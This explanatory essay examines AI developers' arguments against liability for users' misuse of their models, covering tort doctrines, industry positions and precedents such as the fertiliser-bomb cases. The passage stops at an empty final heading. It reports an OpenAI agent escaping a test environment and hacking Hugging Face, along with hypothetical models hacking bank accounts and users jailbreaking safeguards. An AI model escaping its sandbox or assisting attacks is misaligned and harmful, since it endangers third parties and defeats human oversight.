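# AI developers' opposition to liability for misuse of their models

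## What would it mean to hold an AI developer liable for someone else's misuse?

AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have argued, in various forms and chiefly in the United States, that when a person uses an AI model to do harm, the law should hold that person responsible and not the company that trained the model. Liability here means a legal duty to pay for harm or accept another court-ordered remedy. Most of it falls under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, says tort law is meant to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish it. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. State legislatures can change it and Congress can override it, so the dispute over AI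 is taking place in courts, state legislatures and Congress.

Misuse can involve up to four parties. The developer trains the model. A deployer builds the model into a product or service and offers it to others. The user gives the model instructions, and the injured third party may never have used the model. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains models and runs the chatbot ChatGPT on them.

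A deployer, or anyone else with enough access, can also alter a model after the developer has finished with it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how such changes can add capabilities or remove safeguards. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and someone else might later undo that training. The danger may be greater with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change.

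### Misuse, malfunction and accidents in testing

People who argue about "AI liability" are often arguing about different events. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) offers a useful early way to sort them, using three hypothetical cases: intentional misuse, a model misbehaving by itself, and careless development.

In their misuse case, a company releases a system without checking how people might abuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Real lawsuits of this type now exist. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that survivors have filed 30 suits accusing OpenAI of assisting and encouraging the attacker and of failing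 to alert the police. Months before the attack, OpenAI had considered warning the police but closed the attacker's account instead, and the attacker opened another. The roles are even clearer in a suit covered in Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, claims that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. She is the alleged user, OpenAI is the developer and Gates is the injured third party.

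A malfunction differs from misuse because nobody has to intend harm. Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagined a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Many actual suits concern harm to the user, and in these there may be no wrongdoer for the company to blame. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three such suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

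A model can cause harm during testing, before it has any outside user. In the 2024 article's hypothetical, a worm written by a model under evaluation escapes the test environment. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

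The misuse cases are the only ones in which a developer can answer that the law should pursue the misuser instead. Public debate often combines all three kinds of case, and so does some of the litigation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint, filed by Florida's attorney general in June 2026, that covers teenage suicides, a campus shooting and invented court citations. Harrison Dupré's total of more than 50 harm suits against OpenAI likewise includes both injuries to users and injuries to people around them, so it is a poor measure of misuse.

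Some cases are also hard to classify as either user misuse or model failure. A chatbot might confirm a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, and he might then kill her. The killing is the user's act, but Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this example as a model failure, for which the family perhaps should not need further proof that the developer was careless.

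### The main liability rules

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must normally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. The standard example is a driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, made "reasonable care" a familiar phrase in AI policy. For an AI developer, reasonable care might mean testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and adding safeguards that work reasonably well. Courts usually treat a departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

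**Strict liability** makes a defendant liable for harm no matter how careful they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, but they note that courts rarely extend it. Courts also tend not to apply strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That limit applies more naturally to an open-weight model than to one that the developer runs on its own servers and can switch off.

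**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. Lawyers often call it strict because the injured person need not prove carelessness, but in practice states combine strict and fault-based tests in different ways. It generally does not cover harm from misuse that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" is unsettled.

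All of these rules require causation, which has two parts. The harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (or, in a product case, without the defect), and the connection is direct enough that it is fair to make the defendant pay. The defendant does not have to be the only cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a standard jury instruction, negligence can be a legal cause of an injury even when it combined with other causes. A user and a developer can therefore both be liable for the same attack.

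The developer's natural reply is that the user's crime was an **intervening act**, a later act by another person that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts once treated almost any crime this way. The modern test is narrower, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) sets out California's version. A careless defendant remains liable despite someone else's later crime unless it proves that it neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that a person would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. Other states may differ. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits were socially undesirable.

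### Who sues, and when

The money in a private suit goes to the victims. Compensatory damages cover their losses, including pain and suffering, and in exceptional cases a court adds punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A civil penalty is a sum the government seeks for a breach of the law, and it does not have to match anyone's loss. Florida's attorney general is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. He is also seeking damages on behalf of the state's people, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices and take away profits from conduct the state considers risky. The difference between damages and penalties matters when reading a bill because a legislature can let a state seek penalties without giving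 victims a new right to sue, or block victims' suits but leave the penalties in place.

Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but regulation can apply earlier. A statute might require a developer to test its model before release and let an agency fine it for skipping the test, even if nobody is hurt. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and see tort law as a supplement to it. Breaking a safety statute is powerful evidence of negligence, while obeying one helps the defendant but does not normally end the case. A **safe harbour**, also called a liability shield, goes further and protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

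### One attack under different rules

Suppose a developer offers a frontier model through its website. A user asks for help disabling a hospital network's computers, and the model refuses. The user then gets past the safeguards (a "jailbreak") by disguising the request as a security exercise, and gets the help. The resulting attack injures thirty patients, with losses of $40 million. None of the patients has ever used the model.

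The user is liable under every rule because they caused the harm on purpose. But the user has only $15,000 and can't pay what a court would award, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof". The patients therefore need to know whether they can also collect from the developer.

Under negligence, a developer's liability depends on what it did. If the jailbreak had circulated online for two months and the developer knew of it but left it open, the patients would argue that a reasonable company would have fixed it, that the user could not have managed the attack without the model, and that an attack of this type was foreseeable. If they persuaded the jury, the developer would pay some or all of the $40 million, depending on how the state divides damages among wrongdoers. If instead the developer had tested the model thoroughly and watched for abuse, and the user found a trick that nobody had seen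 before, a jury would probably find no lack of care, and the patients would have only the user's $15,000 to share. They would also lose against the careless developer if the user could have carried out the same attack without the model.

The developer might argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer would then have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. If it had to prove the safeguards were sufficient, the case would again depend on how careful the developer had been.

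Under strict liability, the developer pays whether the attacker used a known jailbreak that the developer had ignored or a new one. The patients still have to prove causation, but not carelessness. Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of strict liability would reach too far. In his example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the developer would have to pay because its model taught well. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and the hospital attack might or might not fall within it.

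The outcome under product liability would probably fall between these results. The patients would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product, and then that it had a design defect because a simple disguise got past its safeguards. The defect would be harder to prove if the trick had been previously unknown.

If only the user is liable, the developer owes nothing, even for the jailbreak it knew about and ignored. The patients, their insurers or the public bear nearly the whole loss. Ramakrishnan writes that some people in the industry appear to favour this result. He cites a June 2024 post in which the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should owe nothing for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", though he accepts that it is unclear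 how far their liability should extend.

Under a safe harbour, a developer's liability depends on the conditions the statute sets. A statute might protect any developer that publishes a safety plan and a test report before release. This developer would then owe nothing if it had published both, even though it left a known jailbreak open; if it had not, the patients could sue for negligence as before. If the statute also required developers to fix known jailbreaks promptly, this developer would lose its protection. A demanding safe harbour therefore works rather like a negligence rule that the legislature has spelled out in advance, while an undemanding one comes close to making only the user liable. Illinois's SB 3444 is one bill that has brought the idea into the AI debate. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even conditional shields would weaken companies' reasons to do more than the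 conditions require, while knowledge of AI safety is still immature.

### The dispute

Opponents of developer liability say that the person who chose to do harm should be held responsible, and that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee or control everything people do with it. Supporters reply that the developer decides what the model can do and which safeguards it has, and is often the only party able to pay damages. Much of the argument is therefore about cases where the developer was careless and the user cannot pay.

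Many frontier AI companies acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their models, and some of their leaders speak of catastrophe. Those statements could matter in court because they tend to show that such misuse was foreseeable. They also raise the question of whether it is consistent for a company to warn that its models might help someone cause a catastrophe and still maintain that it should not have to pay if someone does.

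## What is the case for holding misusers, and not model builders, liable?

There are several arguments for holding only the misuser liable, and most proponents rely on two or three. Some are about fairness, some about what a developer can prevent, and some about the side effects of lawsuits. Several are much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted models, which a developer runs on its own servers.

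### What companies told the White House in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, a federal strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The replies are a good source for companies' general views because they were not limited to one bill.

In its March 2025 response, Google made the plainest statement about misuse, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." It proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in a model's life should bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step. It wrote that the original developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over what a deployer does with a model. Google was discussing how lawmakers should divide duties for high-risk AI systems, so the passage is not a full theory of tort law. *America crafts an AI action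 plan*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, gives a blunter example, in which someone uses a future version of Google's Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google would not want to be responsible, apparently because it had not known what that person would do.

Google's two statements are not entirely consistent. If responsibility depends on control, a developer that runs its own chatbot should be responsible for how well it refuses dangerous requests and closes abusive accounts. But the exemption for misuse applies regardless of how much control the developer has.

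OpenAI (2025) asked for protection on other grounds, citing competition with China and the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year. It proposed that companies in a voluntary security partnership with the federal government should receive "liability protections", including pre-emption of state rules on frontier model security. One of its listed principles was that developers and users should follow common-sense safety standards and be accountable when they don't. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained that state laws treat AI like social media, when it is more like electricity.

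Meta wrote mostly about open-weight models. Platformer quotes Meta's warning that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports Meta's complaint that differing state rules raise costs. Meta had explained its view of responsibility a year earlier, when a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was studying open-weight models. Meta (2024) asked policymakers to concentrate on how people use AI and to divide responsibility along the chain of companies "with a focus on end-use". It also wrote that people are ultimately responsible for how they use a tool, but in a passage about copyright that does not address physical or financial harm.

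Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, used the slogan "Regulate harms, not AI model development" as a heading in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). The Abundance Institute (2025), a policy group, addressed misuse directly by proposing that a law could limit what developers of general-purpose models owe for damage that third parties do with those models.

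### Blame belongs to the person who chose to do harm

Matt Perault of a16z gives a simple version of the argument from blame in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He writes that a murderer is liable whatever tool they used, and that when someone attacks a person with a hammer, lawmakers do not respond with rules on how to make hammers. Most people share the underlying intuition that a man who decides to poison his wife is far more culpable than a company whose chatbot answered his questions about poisons.

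But murder is a crime, while tort law determines who should pay for a loss, and more than one party can be at fault. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and an intruder injures a tenant, the tenant may have a good claim against the landlord. California's jury instructions likewise allow for several legal causes of one injury. A developer can be much less guilty than the attacker and still have been careless. The argument from blame is strong if the developer took reasonable care, but a negligence rule already protects that developer.

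Victims often cannot collect from the misuser, who may be anonymous, abroad or broke. In the hospital example above, making only the misuser pay would leave nearly all of the loss with the patients, who did nothing wrong. This alone doesn't show that the developer should pay instead, since a rich bystander doesn't owe a robbery victim compensation just because the robber is poor. There must be a further reason to hold the developer liable, such as its carelessness or its ability to prevent the attack.

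### The developer cannot see or control later uses

Google argues that developers lack that ability. In its comments to the NTIA, Google (2024) wrote that upstream developers cannot verify the end uses of open models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune's *Godmother of AI says California's AI bill will harm US ecosystem* (2024) that no developer can foresee every possible use of its model.

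The argument is persuasive when a separate deployer stands between the developer and the user. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model. The bank knows who its customers are, decides whether the agent can move money, and can keep records of what the agent does. The developer may know little more than that a bank uses its model. If a thief tricks the agent into emptying an account, the bank was probably in a better position than the developer to prevent the theft.

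A standard way to compare such positions in law and economics is to ask which party could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that this party, now usually called the **least-cost avoider**, should bear the accident's cost. It then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose that one jailbreak leads to attacks on hospitals, with an expected loss of $5 million a year. The developer could close the jailbreak for $200,000, or 200 hospitals could each spend $100,000 on better defences, for a total of $20 million. The developer is the least-cost avoider, and fixing the jailbreak saves $4.8 million overall. If a $500 software update would protect each hospital just as well, the total for the hospitals would be $100,000, and they would be the least-cost avoiders.

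The attacker could have avoided the harm at no expense by not attacking, which is a good reason to hold the attacker liable, as the law already does. But some people attack anyway, so it is more useful to compare the remaining parties, who might still change their behavior if they faced having to pay damages.

The developer of a hosted model can often take precautions more easily than anyone else. It receives the requests, so it can refuse them, look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and fix a jailbreak for every user at once. It keeps much of this control even when it sells access to deployers through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model. The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank, told the US standards agency NIST that developers offering such access must enforce their own usage policies, require content moderation and let users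 and deployers report abuse. This control has limits. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, opened a second account after OpenAI closed the first. Monitoring also takes away some of users' privacy, which the simple calculation above does not include.

A developer that releases an open-weight model but does not deploy it never receives users' requests. Releasing a model means publishing its trained parameters, and deploying it means running it in a system that people use. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) calls the distinction between the two the crux of the dispute over open source. When the NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of published parameters, Meta answered that it knew of no technical method that determined and well-resourced people could not overcome.

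| What can the developer do? | Its own chatbot | Access through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | Yes | Usually, though it may not know who the end user is | No |
| Refuse a dangerous request | Yes, unless the user finds a jailbreak | Yes, unless the user finds a jailbreak | Only until someone removes the safeguards |
| Fix a jailbreak after release | Yes, for all users | Yes, for all users | Only in new versions, since old copies remain in use |
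| Ban a misuser | Yes, though they may open a new account | Through the deployer, or by cutting the deployer off | No |
| Test before release, or decide against release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for open-weight models. Their developers give up control over later uses, but they do so by choice and can test the model first. Meta told the NTIA that it relies on assessment before release for this reason. It had published only a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, a speech-generation model, because it worried about voice impersonation. Meta also advised all developers to assume that bad actors might obtain their models and to "act accordingly".

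It would therefore be unreasonable to blame an open-weight developer for failing to stop a particular user, but a court could still ask whether releasing the model was careless given what the developer knew. The answer will often be uncertain because other people can add new capabilities later. Williams and colleagues accept that original developers are unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every modification, but they expect that regulators will need to make developers reduce such risks, partly because developers generally have the resources to do so.

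### A model is a general-purpose tool

Andrew Ng's version of the argument is the best known. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter opposing SB 1047, Ng distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb that contain one are applications. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would close or make motors "so tiny as to be useless for most applications" (quoted in From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability*). He concludes that regulators should deal with applications and leave the technology alone.

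Ng is right that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. Chemistry knowledge that helps a student can also help a poisoner, and a developer that had to prevent all harmful uses might make its model worse for everyone.

The rule in his example is unusually harsh, however, because it goes well beyond negligence and makes the manufacturer pay for every harmful use, no matter how careful it was. Motor manufacturers already face liability for defective motors. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points out that cars, electrical appliances and houses all have to meet safety rules. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, asks in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* why AI should get a "free pass" that no other industry gets. Marcus overstates this, since American law gives special protection to some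 industries, including vaccine makers and telephone companies.

The motor is also a poor comparison for a hosted model, because a motor will turn even inside a bomb, but a model can refuse at least some requests for help with building one. The largest developers also sell applications as well as technology. ChatGPT is an application in Ng's sense, so a law that regulated only applications would still cover OpenAI when it runs ChatGPT.

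Dean Ball makes a more careful version of the tool argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He compares AI to electricity, telephones, railways and the internet, which he calls platform technologies because so much other activity depends on them. Their providers have broad protection from liability for customers' misuse. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody would sue it over a crime committed using its electricity. Ball thinks that making platform providers pay for all misuse would amount to charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself", meaning the harms people cause one another in ordinary life.

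Ball adds that the usual legal limits on liability would not help an AI developer much. The requirement that a harm be foreseeable does limit a railway's liability, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of an intelligent machine is foreseeable. In his parable, humans still have the minds of apes, and someone discovers a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. The finder fences it off and sells the water. Ball says the finder should not be liable for everything that anyone ever does with intelligence, at least if we want somebody to keep selling the water.

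The parable of the spring suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. The seller parts with the water once and never learns what the drinker plans to do, but a hosted frontier model receives each request separately, and the developer can make it refuse some of them. Foreseeability alone also wouldn't make a developer liable under a negligence rule, which requires carelessness and causation as well.

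The comparison with telephones has a similar weakness. A telephone company carries words the fraudster chose, while a model may write the fraudulent message itself. Ball also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and argues that statutes and regulators deal with their harms better than lawsuits do. His analogy therefore supports protecting AI developers from lawsuits only if other rules take their place.

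### Nobody agrees on what a safe model looks like

A negligence case compares the defendant with a reasonable developer, but critics say nobody yet knows what a reasonable developer would do. Meta told the NTIA in 2024 that regulation would be "redundant at best" if it came before common standards and technical work had matured. Ball raises a similar concern about courts. If safety standards came from lawsuits, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would probably write the first important ones, in whatever order accidents happened and based on the odd facts of each case. Most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement and create no precedent, so developers might wait a long time for guidance. Ball also worries that a single bad ruling could delay American AI by many months while China caught up.

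His concern about guidance is reasonable, but he exaggerates how little people know. His paper lists several precautions that a system of oversight might encourage, including resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests and government testing before release, and he writes that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for them. The list doesn't specify how much testing is enough, but some cases would not require a precise standard. In the hospital example, a jury could find the developer careless for ignoring a known jailbreak without deciding what an ideal safety programme looks like.

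Some supporters of liability draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, argues that because no one knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, their developers should be strictly liable for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a court does not have to define reasonable care. The developer expects to pay for the harm and decides how much to spend on preventing it. But it also pays for harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented. The lack of standards is therefore a serious problem for a negligence rule, but not necessarily for every form of liability.

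### Liability would end open-weight releases and burden small firms

Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that a model builder cannot practically ensure that nobody will use its model to do great damage, and that open-source developers would suffer most from having to try. In *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, he added that ambiguous requirements would exclude contributors without revenue to pay for lobbyists, auditors and lawyers. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Mark Lemley, a law professor there, explains the industry's concern that a company like Google can set up compliance and monitoring systems much more easily than a startup, and that the publisher of open-source code cannot track what other people change.

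Ball thinks any liability rule would in practice become strict liability for open-weight models. A developer can always protect a closed model more thoroughly, so a victim's lawyer could always argue that a safer alternative was available. A jury could still decide that the benefits of publishing the model outweighed the additional risk, but the developer would have to go through a lawsuit to find out, and some developers would probably prefer not to publish.

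A company that gives a model away receives only a small part of the value that researchers, startups and other users get from it. If the company must pay for all the harm from misuse, it may withhold models that would do more good than harm. This is less of a problem for a company that sells access to a hosted model, because its customers pay for much of the benefit.

Bengio replies that he has always supported open source but does not think it is good in all circumstances. According to the LawAI commentary, it makes little sense to justify large public investments in AI by competition with China and then give China open access to some of the most powerful American systems. Ball himself wrote in 2025 that the benefits of frontier open-weight models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this might not hold for later models. If releasing a future model were likely to do more harm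 than good, discouraging that release would be a reason to impose liability.

The argument about small firms is weaker when the rule covers only frontier developers. In its 2024 comments, Meta cited estimates that training the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and companies with budgets like that can afford lawyers. Small firms more often deploy someone else's model, so a rule that protects developers could hurt them. If Google owes nothing for misuse and responsibility moves to the deployer, a startup using Google's model may become the main target for lawsuits. a16z speaks for small companies, which it calls "Little Tech", so its interests may conflict with Google's.

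### Misuse is already illegal

Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the law makes no exceptions for AI and that a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that AI was involved. They want governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and to fill any gaps. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that a16z likewise told lawmakers that someone who commits fraud with an AI system has still committed fraud. The firm also said that states should be able to enforce their own criminal and civil laws against harmful uses. Perault accepts that enforcement could cost money, since prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share more information.

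Ball gives one of the best replies, even though he opposes tort liability for misuse. He imagines AI agents that make it possible to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law addressed only the users, the police would have to investigate each fraud while the developer had little or no obligation to prevent the next one. Ball calls it "fundamentally unjust" to place this whole burden on law enforcement and therefore on taxpayers. He thinks any sound system must make developers bear at least a meaningful part of the cost.

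The appeal to existing law is also weaker than it seems, because existing law includes negligence. Ball considers it almost certain that tort liability already applies to frontier developers for at least some harms. Perault himself says that in the early internet, developers, applications and users were all accountable if they broke the law. His argument is a reason to oppose new rules on how companies build models, but exempting developers from ordinary tort law would itself change existing law.

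### Are lawsuits a good way to hold developers responsible?

Much of Ball's argument is that lawsuits are a bad remedy, even if developers are sometimes at fault. He writes that in the mid-twentieth century, scholars and judges including Calabresi turned American tort law into a tool of economic policy. They wanted manufacturers to pay for the accidents their products caused, so they applied strict liability to products and made negligence easier to prove. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment were struggling to afford insurance, as were day-care providers and local governments. Ball acknowledges that later reforms, such as caps on some damages and stricter rules on scientific evidence, made the system more predictable.

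He also finds it wasteful. By most estimates, only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries, which works outside the ordinary courts, delivers an estimated 85%. This is a good argument for a compensation fund but a poor one for making only the misuser liable, because victims of a penniless attacker would receive nothing.

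Finally, Ball worries that lawyers sue whoever has the most money, regardless of who is most to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese startup Monica AI that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Observers were concerned about its lack of safeguards. Ball thinks that if a business had used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target for an American lawsuit, however small its part in the harm. The injured person would still have to prove their case, but even a weak suit is expensive to defend and may push a company to settle.

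Ball thinks developers should sometimes be liable too. He would keep them liable for their own accidents, and in April 2025 he gave the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. Over a year later, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. For misuse by customers, he would protect developers from tort suits only if they accepted certification and yearly audits by private bodies that the government oversees. They would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or with gross negligence.

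## Can developers already be sued when a user does harm?

Developers can already be sued, because general tort law does not exempt them. People have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT users did to themselves or others. Winning is harder, and as of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered a developer to pay for a user's attack on someone else. In several of the main cases, OpenAI is still asking the judge to dismiss the claims.

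Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey tried to predict how such suits would go in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers who are not lawyers. They concluded that misuse by third parties exposes developers to significant liability, but that courts' treatment of it is uncertain and may differ markedly between states. They also thought that a developer would increase its exposure by neglecting the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards against misuse.

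### Does a developer owe a stranger anything?

A negligence claim first requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. It matters little that the patients in the hospital example never bought or used the model, because American courts stopped requiring a contract between manufacturer and victim about a century ago. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders, in a case where a defective car went out of control and hit another car.

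Whether a defendant owes a duty of care depends largely on whether the victim is complaining about something the defendant did or something it failed to do. People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk, but generally have no duty to stop another person's crime. Someone who overhears a threat on a bus, for example, need not call the police. The main exception is for special relationships, such as that between a therapist and a patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

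A year earlier, the same court had upheld a verdict against a defendant that encouraged someone else's wrongdoing. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The motorist's family did not need to show a special relationship, because the station's contest had created the risk, even though the teenagers did the driving.

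Plaintiffs suing AI developers often make both kinds of complaint. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police alleges a failure to act, so it probably requires a special relationship like the therapist's. The claim that ChatGPT gave an attacker useful advice is about what OpenAI's own product did, which is closer to the radio contest. A developer may still face the second kind of claim after defeating the first.

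Negligence law protects people against physical injury much more readily than against purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases where a model itself behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Until they do, someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud may have a weaker claim than a patient injured in the hospital attack.

### The fertiliser bombs

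Even a careless developer can argue that the user's crime broke the causal chain. But American courts often follow a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a crime does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest.

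Two cases about fertiliser bombs are among the best precedents for developers. On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, and killed 168 people. Ammonium nitrate comes in a dense grade for farms and a less dense grade for explosives. Victims sued ICI, a manufacturer, alleging that it had sold the explosive grade as fertiliser.

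In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit over the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court ruled for ICI. According to LexPlug's brief of the case for law students, the court applied Oklahoma law, under which a manufacturer is not liable when a stranger's independent, intentional crime was unforeseeable and caused the injuries. The judges thought the bombing unforeseeable partly because few people could have built such a complicated bomb. The product liability claim failed because the fertiliser was no more dangerous than its ordinary buyer, a farmer, would expect.

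*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) arose from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the towers, sued several fertiliser companies, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. A different federal appeals court held that the companies had no duty to prevent such a use. It reasoned that the bombers had turned a safe product into something else by combining it with other chemicals, and that their crime broke the causal chain.

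*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, a notice from the Washington Legal Foundation, describes the first decision broadly. The foundation had filed a brief in the case arguing that manufacturers are not liable "under most circumstances" when criminals use their products to injure people, and it reports that the court agreed. But the ruling depended on the crime being unforeseeable, so a court could accept it and still find that a particular misuse of an AI model was foreseeable.

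AI developers would have trouble arguing that they never imagined criminals using their models, because they test for dangerous requests, train models to refuse them and publish accounts of the misuse they detect. The reasoning about complexity may also work against them. If few people had the skill to build a fertiliser bomb in 1995, a model that supplies that skill makes an attack more foreseeable.

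If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million would use it to plan serious violence, that is 500 people. The developer could reply that nearly all of its users are harmless, and a court that looked at the percentage might call an attack unforeseeable. If the court looked at the number of people instead, it would probably expect an attack sooner or later. The developer also sees the requests as they arrive, whereas ICI could not watch what a farm-supply customer did with a sack of fertiliser.

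The fertiliser comparison works better for open-weight models, which a misuser may alter before causing harm, as the World Trade Center bombers altered the fertiliser. The Port Authority's proposed additive is rather like a safeguard trained into a model, and the court did not require the companies to use it. The ruling is the best support in case law for developers who publish their models, although a victim could still argue that a developer knew how easily people could remove its safeguards.

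### The product-misuse defence

In product liability cases, a manufacturer can similarly argue that its product was safe for its purpose and that misuse caused the injury. For example, someone who loses a finger while using a lawnmower to trim a hedge may be unable to hold the manufacturer liable.

Under California's standard jury instruction, product misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce what the manufacturer pays, because the jury can divide responsibility among everyone at fault.

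A ban in a developer's terms of service can help either side in a lawsuit. If a company forbids customers to use its chatbot to plan violence, it can say that the attacker broke the rules. But the ban also suggests that the company expected some people to try, and a more specific ban makes it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

### Helping a wrongdoer

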